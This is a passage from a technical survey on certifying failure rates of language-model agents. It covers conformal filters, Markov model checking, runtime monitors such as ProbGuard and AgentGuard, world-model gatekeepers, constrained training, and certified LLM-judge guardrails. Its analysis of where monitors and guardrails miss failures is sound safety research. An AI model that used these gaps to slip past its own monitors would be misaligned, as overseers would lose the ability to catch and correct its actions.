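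A filter reaches the floor only if it refuses nothing except complete failures. If its score contains no information about errors, the released answers are as bad on average as the refused ones, and the filter has to refuse everything. The refund agent's failure rate of 1.1 in 10,000 is only slightly above its tolerance of 1 in 10,000, so the floor is about 10 conversations a month. But if the best available score can only pick out a group that contains 5 percent of conversations and half of the failures, the company has to refuse a fifth of that group, or 10,000 conversations a month.

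The floor applies to the error rate among released answers, which not every paper measures. Pang and colleagues measure errors per case, dividing the number of wrong answers released by the total number of cases, including refusals. If a filter releases 20 of 100 answers and 5 of those are wrong, the error rate is 5 percent by their measure and 25 percent by Kotte's. Limiting errors per case requires refusing at least μ − ε of cases, or 14 percent in the 72-billion-parameter model example. The company can use errors per case to budget its losses, but a customer who has received an answer needs to know the error rate among released answers.

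### Kotte's tests

Kotte's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It covers 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and tolerance, with six open models, eight datasets and tolerances from 5 to 20 percent. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, choosing among options and extracting data into a fixed format. For each combination, Kotte looked for a threshold that could be certified at 90 percent confidence, using three different bounds:

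| Bound | Combinations certified | Of 88 with low variance | Of 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 |

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance of the losses. The betting bound resembles Wald's test in that it certifies a threshold when a gambler who bets on a low error rate has multiplied the stake by ten. None of the certified combinations exceeded its tolerance on the test data. In repeats with five random splits, each bound had one violation, always for the same combination.

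Even the best bound certified only 11 percent of the combinations, mainly because the models made too many errors. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, five of the models had an average error rate of 80 percent, so they would have to refuse at least 78 percent of questions to meet a tolerance of 10 percent. The scores were also often poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions, a correct answer had an 82 percent chance of scoring higher than a wrong one when the score was the agreement among ten sampled replies, and a 62 percent chance when the score was based on the gap between the two most probable tokens.

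Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example from news articles to social media. With a fixed threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10 percent tolerance in 14 of 16 transfers. This is unsurprising, since the models' error rates on the new data were 40 to 84 percent, and they would have had to refuse at least a third of cases to meet the tolerance.

An adaptive method, which changes the threshold as feedback arrives, also failed in 14 of 16 transfers, but its printed update rule appears to have the wrong sign. The filter releases an answer if its score is at least λₜ, and the rule is

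$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\gamma(\varepsilon-\text{loss}_t),$$

where γ is the step size and the loss is zero for a refusal. After a loss above ε, the rule lowers the threshold, so the filter releases more answers when it should release fewer. After a series of refusals, it raises the threshold and refuses even more.

The results fit this reading. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the adaptive method refused at most 10 percent of cases despite the high error rates, and in another 4 it refused more than 90 percent. Larger steps led to fewer refusals on average, although they should make a correct rule react faster to errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about adaptive methods in general. The same doubt applies to Kotte's positive result on gradual shifts, where violations fell from 15 to 1 of 25 cases. A rule that drifts towards refusing everything would also cause few violations.

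Even with the sign corrected, the rule would probably still miss Kotte's target, because it limits errors as a share of all cases rather than of released answers. If it held errors at 10 percent of all cases while releasing half of the answers, 20 percent of the released answers would be wrong.

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that also receives the correct labels for refused cases. It had no violations in the 16 transfers, and it released 65 to 97 percent of answers on easier data. Kotte attributes the adaptive method's failure to missing feedback on refused cases, and argues that no method without this feedback can guarantee the tolerance under arbitrary shifts. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong. But an adversary could do the same to the monitor, which also decides before it receives the label, so the proof doesn't show that feedback on refused cases solves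 the problem.

### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Conformal guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average. If 10 percent of customers write in Spanish and the rest in English, the set of departments can omit the correct one for 55 percent of Spanish messages and 5 percent of English ones and still have an overall error rate of 10 percent.

A similar problem arises if the company acts automatically whenever the set contains a single department. Suppose 50 of 100 messages get single-department sets, 8 of which are wrong, and the larger sets for the other 50 omit the correct department twice. The overall error rate is again 10 percent, but it is 16 percent for the messages the company handles automatically.

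Ideally, the error rate would be at most 10 percent for every kind of message, but no method can guarantee this for every distribution and still be useful. If a kind of message makes up one in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 messages has only a 0.1 percent chance of containing one, so the data almost always look the same whether or not the model sorts such messages correctly. To be valid in both cases, the method has to keep nearly every department for them. Almost every free-text message is this rare in its exact wording, so the method would have to keep nearly every department for nearly every message. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a formal version of this result for prediction sets in 2014. A company can get around it by assuming that similar messages have similar error rates, but the calibration data can't fully confirm this assumption.

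The company can get guarantees for a limited number of groups, such as English and Spanish messages, by calibrating a separate threshold for each. The proof by ranks then applies within each group. Each group needs enough cases of its own, so with conformal risk control and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, 20 groups would take about 200,000 labelled conversations.

When groups overlap, calibrating a separate threshold for every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2024) instead let the threshold vary with features of the prompt, which can provide a guarantee for each group.

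The software must also be able to identify the group before it releases the answer, so the company can't set a separate threshold for hostile users. The company can set one for conversations with a forwarded e-mail or a failed identity check, but the guarantee for such a group still averages over the honest and hostile users in it.

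## Calculating failure probabilities from Markov models and world models

Tests and conformal filters treat a conversation as a single case that goes well or badly. Probabilistic model checking breaks the conversation into steps, assigns each step a probability, and calculates how likely a failure is from any point onwards. The main difficulty is finding the right steps and probabilities.

### States, transitions and PCTL

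A Markov chain can describe the agent as well as its customers, again on the assumption that only the current state affects what happens next. Suppose that the refund agent starts each conversation in the state "talking" and that every turn in this state has one of four results:

| Result of the turn | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps talking | Talking | 0.70 |
| The identity check succeeds | Verified | 0.20 |
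| The conversation ends | Ended | 0.099 |
| The agent pays without a check | Wrong refund | 0.001 |

These figures describe a much worse agent than the one in earlier examples. Let x be the probability that a conversation in the "talking" state ever reaches a wrong refund. After one more turn, this probability is still x if the agent keeps talking, 1 if it has just paid wrongly, and 0 in the other two cases. Therefore

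$$x = 0.70\,x + 0.20\times 0 + 0.099\times 0 + 0.001\times 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.001}{0.30}\approx 0.33\%.$$

To meet its tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per conversation, the agent would need a wrong-refund probability of at most 3 in 100,000 per turn.

A larger chain has one such equation for each state s:

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'},$$

with x fixed at 1 in the bad states and at 0 in states from which no bad state can be reached. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs, build these linear equations from a description of the chain and solve them.

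PCTL is the language in which the user tells the checker what to calculate. Its main operators describe what happens along a path through the chain:

- **Eventually (F):** P≤0.0001 [F wrong_refund] requires that the probability of ever reaching a wrong refund be at most 1 in 10,000.
- **Always (G):** P≥0.9999 [G ¬wrong_refund] is the same requirement, stated as the probability of never leaving the safe states.
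- **Until (U):** P≤0.0001 [¬verified U refund] limits the probability that a refund occurs while the customer is still unverified.

"Until" matters when the same action can be right or wrong depending on what came before. Suppose the model has only one state for refunds, and 60 percent of verified customers get a refund. The probability of eventually reaching a refund is then about 40 percent, but almost all of those refunds are legitimate. The "until" formula still gives 0.33 percent for wrong refunds. Users can also add a time limit. The probability of a wrong refund within three turns is 0.001 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49), or about 0.22 percent.

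### Leaving some choices open

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in some states. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, where the action "right" might move the agent to the intended square with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and fixing one turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain.

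If the policy is unknown, the checker can look for the worst one. The equation for each state then takes the largest value over the available actions a:

$$x_s=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

The refund company could use this to avoid guessing how customers behave. Suppose that in each turn a customer either asks plainly or tells a story about a lost phone:

| Customer's tactic | Agent keeps talking | Agent pays wrongly | Chance of a wrong refund if the customer always uses this tactic |
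|---|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| Tells a story | 0.80 | 0.002 | 1.0% |

The worst case is 1 percent, and no customer can raise it by switching between the two tactics. This guarantee is family-wide because it holds for every mix of customers and every order of the two tactics. It doesn't cover a tactic that the company left out of the model, such as the forwarded e-mail from a "supervisor". It can also be too strict, because it treats every customer as a skilled fraudster.

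### Where the probabilities come from

Suppose the figure of 0.001 comes from 2 wrong refunds in 2,000 logged turns. Its exact 95 percent interval runs from about 0.00012 to 0.0036. Dividing both ends by 0.30 gives about 4 to 120 failures per 10,000 conversations, so the company can't estimate the failure rate precisely from these logs.

Errors in transition probabilities have a larger effect on the calculated failure probability when a system stays in the same state for a long time. If the agent left the "talking" state with probability 0.001 per turn instead of 0.30, an error of 0.00001 in the wrong-refund probability would change the result by one percentage point.

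The 2,000 turns contain about 600 complete conversations, two of which failed. Counting these failures directly gives the same failure rate as the Markov chain, 0.33 percent, and practically the same interval. If the company estimates every transition by counting over complete conversations, the chain's failure rate for a whole conversation always equals the share of logged conversations that failed. A chain learned this way therefore adds no evidence about the overall failure rate.

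The company can also change one number in the model and recalculate. For example, if a faster identity check succeeded in 40 percent of turns and the agent kept talking in 50 percent, the failure rate would fall to 0.001/0.50, or 0.2 percent. The company can also start tests in a rare state. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 reaches a state where the customer cites a supervisor. If 2,995 tests from this state produce no wrong refund, the failure rate from there is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, so this state contributes less than 1 in a million to the overall rate. Ordinary testing would need about 3 million conversations to support the same bound. This saving assumes that nothing before the rare state affects what happens after it.

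An interval Markov chain accounts for uncertainty about the transition probabilities by giving each one a range instead of a single value. The checker then finds the highest and lowest failure rates that any permitted combination of values can produce. For the refund agent, the 2,000 turns give a range of about 0.68 to 0.72 for "keeps talking". The highest failure rate is then 0.0036/(1 − 0.72), or 1.3 percent, and the lowest is 0.00012/(1 − 0.68), or 0.04 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all four ranges together, the company would need somewhat wider ranges, each with 98.75 percent confidence.

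The steps may also fail together in ways nobody has measured. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider agents whose security rules rely on imperfect detectors, such as a program that looks for personal data and sometimes misses it. They calculate an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a rule, and the bound holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.

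### When the state leaves out history

None of these ranges accounts for the error from giving the chain the wrong states. Suppose the agent makes wrong payments much more often after a failed identity check, perhaps because customers then plead with it. It pays wrongly in 0.01 percent of turns before a failed check and in 0.91 percent afterwards. If a tenth of all turns come after a failed check, the average is 0.1 percent, the same as the figure in the table.

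The chain with a single "talking" state still gives the right failure rate for last month's conversations. But if the chance of leaving that state is 0.30 per turn whether or not the customer has just failed a check, a customer who has just failed one has a 3 percent chance of getting a wrong refund, while the chain gives 0.33 percent. A monitor based on this chain would underestimate the risk ninefold when the risk is highest. The chain's overall figure would also become wrong if more customers began to fail checks. If 30 percent of turns came after a failed check, the true overall rate would rise from 0.33 to about 0.93 percent.

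More data can't correct this error, because the chain averages over the two situations. The company could split "talking" into two states, but it would then have to consider further splits for two failed checks, an angry customer, a forwarded e-mail and so on. Each yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each.

### Monitors that learn from an agent's runs

*SafetyDrift*, a 2026 paper on predicting unsafe behaviour in agents, cites a benchmark in which individually safe actions combined into unsafe behaviour. A monitor that checks one action at a time may detect such a sequence too late. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a Markov chain to warn earlier. Their software describes each state of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts the transitions between these states in recorded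 runs and uses PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state. During a new run, it intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

The counts include a correction for transitions that are possible but rare. If the chain moved from state i to state j in n_ij of n_i cases, and k_i transitions out of i are possible, ProbGuard estimates the probability as

$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

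This prevents the monitor from treating unobserved events as impossible, but it badly distorts the estimated probabilities of rare events. If the refund agent made no wrong refunds in 2,000 turns, the formula would give a probability of 1 in 2,004 per turn and a failure rate of about 0.17 percent, which is 17 times the tolerance.

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. In one version the monitor stopped the agent, and in another it added a warning to the agent's prompt. Some protection would come simply from doing fewer tasks, so the last column gives the unsafe rate that would result from cancelling tasks at random until the same share was completed:

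| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

The monitor did better than random cancellation at every threshold, so its predictions are informative. Warnings gave the most useful balance, cutting unsafe runs by 65 percent while keeping 80 percent of completed tasks. But 14 percent of runs were still unsafe, far more than a company could accept for refunds.

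The results for driving call for more caution. Wang and Wei applied the same method to Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model, and reported warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. But that figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised false alarms in all the safe scenarios. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time across seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds.

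Wang and Wei also calculated how many runs a PAC guarantee would require. To estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for household tasks. They used 30 and say they weren't trying to certify the chains. Even if the chains were certified, a 10-point margin would be too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 5 percent. Wang and Wei note that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states.

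*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes to keep learning an agent's decision process after release. The system monitors the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, updates the decision process with every new transition, and periodically uses Storm to check properties such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps. It can alert a person when a value crosses a limit. Koohestani connected it to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools, but reports no measurements of how accurate the predictions were.

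Another flaw in the proposal is that Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success to predict how likely a fix is. In a decision process, this maximum is the probability of success if the agent always chooses the best tool. Suppose that one tool leads to a fix 20 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and that the agent uses the first in 75 percent of cases and the second in the rest. The agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, but the maximum is 60 percent. To predict the agent's real behaviour, the company should put the observed frequencies of its choices into the model, which turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

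AgentGuard's developers have to define the states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds them from logged runs instead. This saves work, but the states can reflect only distinctions that mattered in those runs. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but conclude that its guarantees still cover only single steps or short horizons.

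### Checking the choices of a language model

If the environment's rules are known, the checker can get the agent's actions by querying the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts with a decision process for a small game. A program describes the current state in a prompt, reads an action from the model's reply, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this until it finds no new states, so it only queries the model about states that the model's actions can lead to. Storm then calculates the probability of failure in the resulting Markov chain.

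In Frozen Lake, a character crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with holes. Four of five small open models each had a 96 to 98 percent probability of falling into the water, compared with 18 percent for a conventional reinforcement-learning agent. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero because its choices could reach only four squares. It could therefore never finish the task, since any path to the goal includes at least seven. In a taxi game, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel.

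These probabilities are exact only for the game and the recorded choices. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. Suppose the refund agent, when it samples normally, pays wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 replies in a certain state. With a fixed seed, the program would almost certainly record a harmless reply, and Storm would report a failure probability of zero. The chain would need the probabilities of all the replies, but the software that Gross and colleagues used didn't provide them.

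The models in these games were also memoryless, since they received only a description of the current state. A support agent receives the whole conversation, so the chain would need a separate state for every possible conversation.

### Treating the text as the state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, do this for short texts. In their program, LLMCHECKER, each state is the full text so far, and the transition probabilities are the language model's token probabilities. To keep the chain small, the program adds tokens at each step in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. All the remaining tokens lead to one terminal state.

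In one test, Gross and colleagues calculated the probability that a continuation of "The player won because" would lean towards male or female words within five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral 7B, the probabilities were 3.65 percent for male words and 0.30 percent for female words. Each calculation needed a Markov chain with more than 250,000 states and took about 13 hours.

The terminal state may contain a large part of the probability. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that following a share α of the probability at each of L steps covers at least α^L of the total, provided the limit k doesn't cut the list of tokens short first. For five tokens and α = 0.8, this is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. If the other 67 percent all leaned towards male words, the true probability for Mistral 7B would be about 71 percent instead of 3.65 percent. In another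 of LLMCHECKER's tests, with α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the guaranteed coverage is 0.6 percent.

A result of zero therefore means only that the program found no violation in the part it explored. LLMCHECKER gave BERT and Gemma-7B a probability of zero for both kinds of words, although neither model produced useful text from that opening. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 over five tokens would require an α of at least 0.99998. Adding the unexplored probability to the result gives a valid upper bound on the failure probability, and BEAVER does this for its tree of possible replies.

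The method can still reveal risks that a single reply doesn't show. Kapoor and colleagues use it to show that models that all refuse a request under greedy decoding can differ greatly in the probability they assign to harmful alternatives.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

The refund agent's log can show whether an identity check succeeded, but not whether the customer was an impostor with stolen documents. A guarantee about impostors needs a model of fraudsters and the identity service as well as the agent. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues extended this idea to AI safety in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that a safety case for a powerful AI system should have three parts:

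- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The refund agent calculation is a very small example, with the Markov chain as the world model, the PCTL formula as the specification, and Storm as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a strict proof or a bound on a probability. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because passing a test doesn't show what happens in situations the test left out.

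ARIA, the British research agency, is trying to put this into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme, which started under Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million. The programme plans a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act, for example in managing an electricity grid, only if the action comes with a suitable guarantee. Since nobody knows the exact probabilities in such a system, the bound should hold for every model M in a family 𝓜:

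$$\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Pr_M[\text{harm}]\le\varepsilon .$$

The interval chain for the refund agent is a simple family of this kind. It contains every chain whose probabilities lie within the four ranges.

ARIA first funded researchers to develop the mathematics and software for writing such models, along with teams to try them in particular industries. It also planned to fund a separate organization to train AI systems for this work. In 2025 it dropped that plan and focused more on the modelling and verification tools, which it expected increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems to be able to use.

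### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, takes a different approach to uncertainty about the world. It proposes software that would assign probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works, update those probabilities as data arrive, and check every proposed action against the hypotheses that remain plausible.

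In a simple form, the rule keeps every hypothesis whose current probability is at least δ times its initial probability. The bound for an action is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that remains:

$$\Pr[\text{harm}\mid \text{action}]\;\le\;\max_{\tau:\;P(\tau\mid \text{data})\,\ge\,\delta P(\tau)}\Pr[\text{harm}\mid \text{action},\tau].$$

If the true hypothesis is on the list, it stays there at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument is the same as for Wald's test, with Λ replaced by the ratio of the true hypothesis's initial probability to its current probability.

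Suppose the refund company sees a new kind of message in which a supervisor approves a refund. It initially assigns a 90 percent probability that these messages are genuine, in which case 1 refund in 10,000 does harm, and a 10 percent probability that a fraud ring is writing them, in which case half of the refunds do harm. Evidence then lowers the probability of the fraud ring to 1 percent, so the average probability that a refund does harm is about 0.5 percent. But with δ = 0.05, the company must keep the fraud hypothesis until its probability falls below 0.5 percent, so the bound on the probability of harm is still 50 percent. A guardrail that allows a 1 percent risk per refund would pass the refund if it used the average and block it if it used the bound.

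Unlike a test on independent draws, the rule doesn't require the data to come from one fixed distribution, as long as the hypotheses describe how the data arise. This makes it attractive for an agent whose customers adapt. But the list of hypotheses must include the true one, or one that predicts at least as much harm. If the company never considers that an employee of the identity service might be selling approvals, the bound can be wrong no matter what the data are. Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities of rich hypotheses, and the bound doesn't cover the errors of a neural network that approximates them.

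### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can build models good enough for strong guarantees about the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, so their conclusions apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers can describe a payment interface completely, but no one has a comparable description of a human body or a society. Even perfect rules for how these systems behave would be of little use without detailed data about their starting conditions. Specifications have a similar problem, because no formula captures everything people mean by "harm".

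Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, argues in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't need a complete model of the world or absolute certainty. A model can leave details open as long as it errs on the safe side, and it only has to cover the task people use the system for. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help people write and check these models, which would make much larger ones practical.

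This reply is convincing when the system acts through a narrow interface. The company can prove that no refund precedes an identity check even if its model allows customers to write anything, because ordinary code blocks the refund function until the check succeeds. The proof requires a correct model of that code and of the payment system, but no model of how people behave.

The reply is much weaker for a general assistant that advises millions of people. A model that errs on the safe side would have to allow for every reaction a reader might have to a text, including dangerous ones, so the gatekeeper would block almost everything. To let useful answers through, the modellers would need evidence about people to rule out some reactions. AI systems could write such a model faster, but a person who can't judge whether it is correct gains little from a proof based on it.

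Doubts about the world model also limit how low a failure bound can be certified. As with contracts between components, the overall bound has to include the chance that the assumption fails. Suppose a verifier proves a bound of 1 in a million assuming the world model is adequate, and experts think there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1 percent, and proving a bound of 1 in a billion instead would hardly change it.

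## Training a system to satisfy a probabilistic specification

Tests, filters and calculations leave the agent's own behaviour unchanged. If the refund agent fails too often, the company can also retrain it. In reinforcement learning, the agent handles many conversations, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The company can add a limit on wrongful refunds to this process as a penalty, a limit on average cost or a limit on probability.

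### Penalties and average costs

With a penalty, the program subtracts a number λ from the reward for each wrongful refund. Suppose that a solved conversation earns a reward of 1 and that training can produce either of two agents:

| Agent | Conversations solved | Wrongful refunds | Average reward, λ = 10 | Average reward, λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.8995 | 0.8988 |
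| Lenient | 92% | 10 in 10,000 | 0.9100 | 0.8950 |

With a penalty of 10, training favours the lenient agent, although its failure rate is ten times the tolerance. The strict agent scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 21. The company can't know this threshold in advance, because it depends on how many more conversations an agent can solve by being careless.

Constrained training fixes the limit and adjusts the penalty instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its expected reward R while its expected cost C stays within a limit d:

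$$\max_\pi \operatorname{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{E}_\pi[C]\le d .$$

A common method raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d.

Dai and colleagues applied this to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. Safe RLHF uses separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, training a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Harmful replies should get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, and the constraint keeps the average cost at or below zero. After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to about 2.5 percent of the test prompts, compared with 53 percent before.

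But the constraint itself permits many more harmful replies than that. If 20 percent of replies have a cost of 4 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average cost is zero. Training could satisfy the constraint by lowering the cost of replies that are already harmless. A limit on average financial loss has the same weakness. The refund company's budget of $8,000 a month is $0.008 per conversation. An agent that wrongly pays $5 in 16 of every 10,000 conversations stays within this budget, but its failure rate is 16 times the tolerance.

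### Limiting the probability itself

A chance constraint, Pr[B] ≤ ε, is a special case of a limit on expected cost, in which a conversation costs 1 if the bad event B occurs and 0 otherwise. The same software can therefore enforce it, as long as the cost is not discounted. Many reinforcement-learning programs do discount, giving later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a wrongful refund at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a refund.

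In practice, training is difficult because failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 90 percent of training batches of 1,000 conversations contain no wrongful refund, so the agent rarely learns anything from the constraint. The company can train on more hostile conversations, which changes the input distribution, or penalize the probability that the agent assigns to a premature refund command, which brings back an average of scores. Both are reasonable ways to train, but the company then has to test the chance constraint itself on separate data.

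### Seldonian algorithms

Philip Thomas and colleagues built such a test into the learning algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called algorithms of this type Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes the requirement as a function g of the trained model θ, where g(θ) ≤ 0 is acceptable, and chooses δ. For the refund agent, g(θ) is the failure rate minus ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

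1. It splits the data at random into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate, the best-performing model among those that it expects to pass the test in step 3.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The algorithm returns an unacceptable model with probability at most δ. This holds no matter how poor a candidate step 2 chooses, because the second part of the data does not influence that choice.

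Doing step 2 well makes the algorithm more likely to return a model. A zero-failure test rejects most agents that only just meet the tolerance, so training should aim for a failure rate well below the tolerance, about 0.1 in 10,000.

Thomas and colleagues first tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. On average, standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian versions kept the difference within a chosen limit. They also used the approach to adjust insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, requiring that low blood sugar not become more common. These experiments showed that the method could work with simple models and a simulator, before anyone tried it on a large language model.

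Chittepu and colleagues (2025) applied the two steps to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method first trains the model under a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then runs a safety test on held-out data. They used it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

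In this result, "safe" means that the average score from a learned cost model stays within a limit, so the guarantee could hold even for the model above that gives harmful replies 20 percent of the time. Replacing the score with a yes-or-no label would turn the limit into a chance constraint, but the label would still come from the cost model.

### What selection does to a guarantee

After a result of "no solution found", a company will want to retrain the agent and test it again on the same held-out conversations. Each new test gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. The same problem arises when the company saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and releases the one with the best test result.

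With M models, the chance that at least one with a failure rate of p or more completes n independent tests without a failure is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the models tend to fail on the same conversations. Setting it equal to δ gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a single fixed model and 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the model was chosen from 20 checkpoints using those tests, the bound is about 2 in 1,000. The company can get a tighter bound by choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 of the conversations and testing only that one on the other 2,000. If there are again no failures, the bound is 1.5 in 1,000.

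The number of candidates grows quickly when the company combines options. In an example from Zollo and colleagues, five instructions and five sample exchanges make 25 possible prompts. Because their bound holds for all the prompts that pass, the company can reuse the same data to pick the most helpful one.

### PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds

The formula with M models is the PAC bound for a finite class. It also applies when the tests are the training examples themselves, but M must then include every model that training could have produced:

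| Models to choose from | 95 percent bound after 3,000 cases without a failure |
|---|---|
| One fixed model | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 20 checkpoints | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 3.3 in 1,000 |
| Every prompt of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 32 percent |
| Every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters | 100 percent |

The last bound conveys no information. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 78 trillion cases without a failure.

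The union bound divides δ equally among the models, but the company can divide δ unequally if it chooses the split before seeing the results. If it expects to release the final checkpoint, for example, it might reserve half of δ for that checkpoint. The bound is then about 1.2 in 1,000 for the final checkpoint and about 2.2 in 1,000 for each of the other 19.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinitely many models. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. If models drawn from Q make no errors on n independent examples, one version of the bound gives

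$$p_Q \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

where p_Q is the average failure rate of models drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved from the initial distribution. If P gives 20 checkpoints equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 20, and 3,000 cases without a failure give a bound of 3.6 in 1,000. This is weaker than the union bound, but the formula also covers choices that nobody could list in advance.

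For large models, such bounds can be informative if the developer can describe the trained model in few bits. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) compressed language models with up to 849 million parameters enough to obtain bounds better than random guessing. They later extended the approach to a model with 70 billion parameters. These bounds apply to errors in predicting text, and doing better than random guessing is a very low standard for a refund agent.

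The results for prompts are more encouraging. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande et al., 2023) uses a language model's probabilities as P, so that natural-sounding prompts receive more weight than random strings. The resulting bounds for an image classifier were often within a few percentage points of the true error rate. Even this margin is hundreds of times the refund agent's tolerance, so for a rare failure, a large held-out test of one finished model is still much more informative.

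### Certifying the prompt of a judge

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, show in detail how to correct for selection. Their guardrail, a filter that allows or blocks messages, is an ordinary language model with a system prompt, the instructions it receives with every message. They look for the prompt that allows the largest number of harmless messages while ensuring, with 90 percent confidence, that the guardrail misses at most a share α of attacks.

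The first method, CPS, uses training data to generate 20 prompts, then tests all of them on separate labelled examples. It calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt, using δ/20. Among the prompts that pass, it chooses the one that allowed the largest number of harmless messages. If none passes, it returns nothing, like a Seldonian algorithm.

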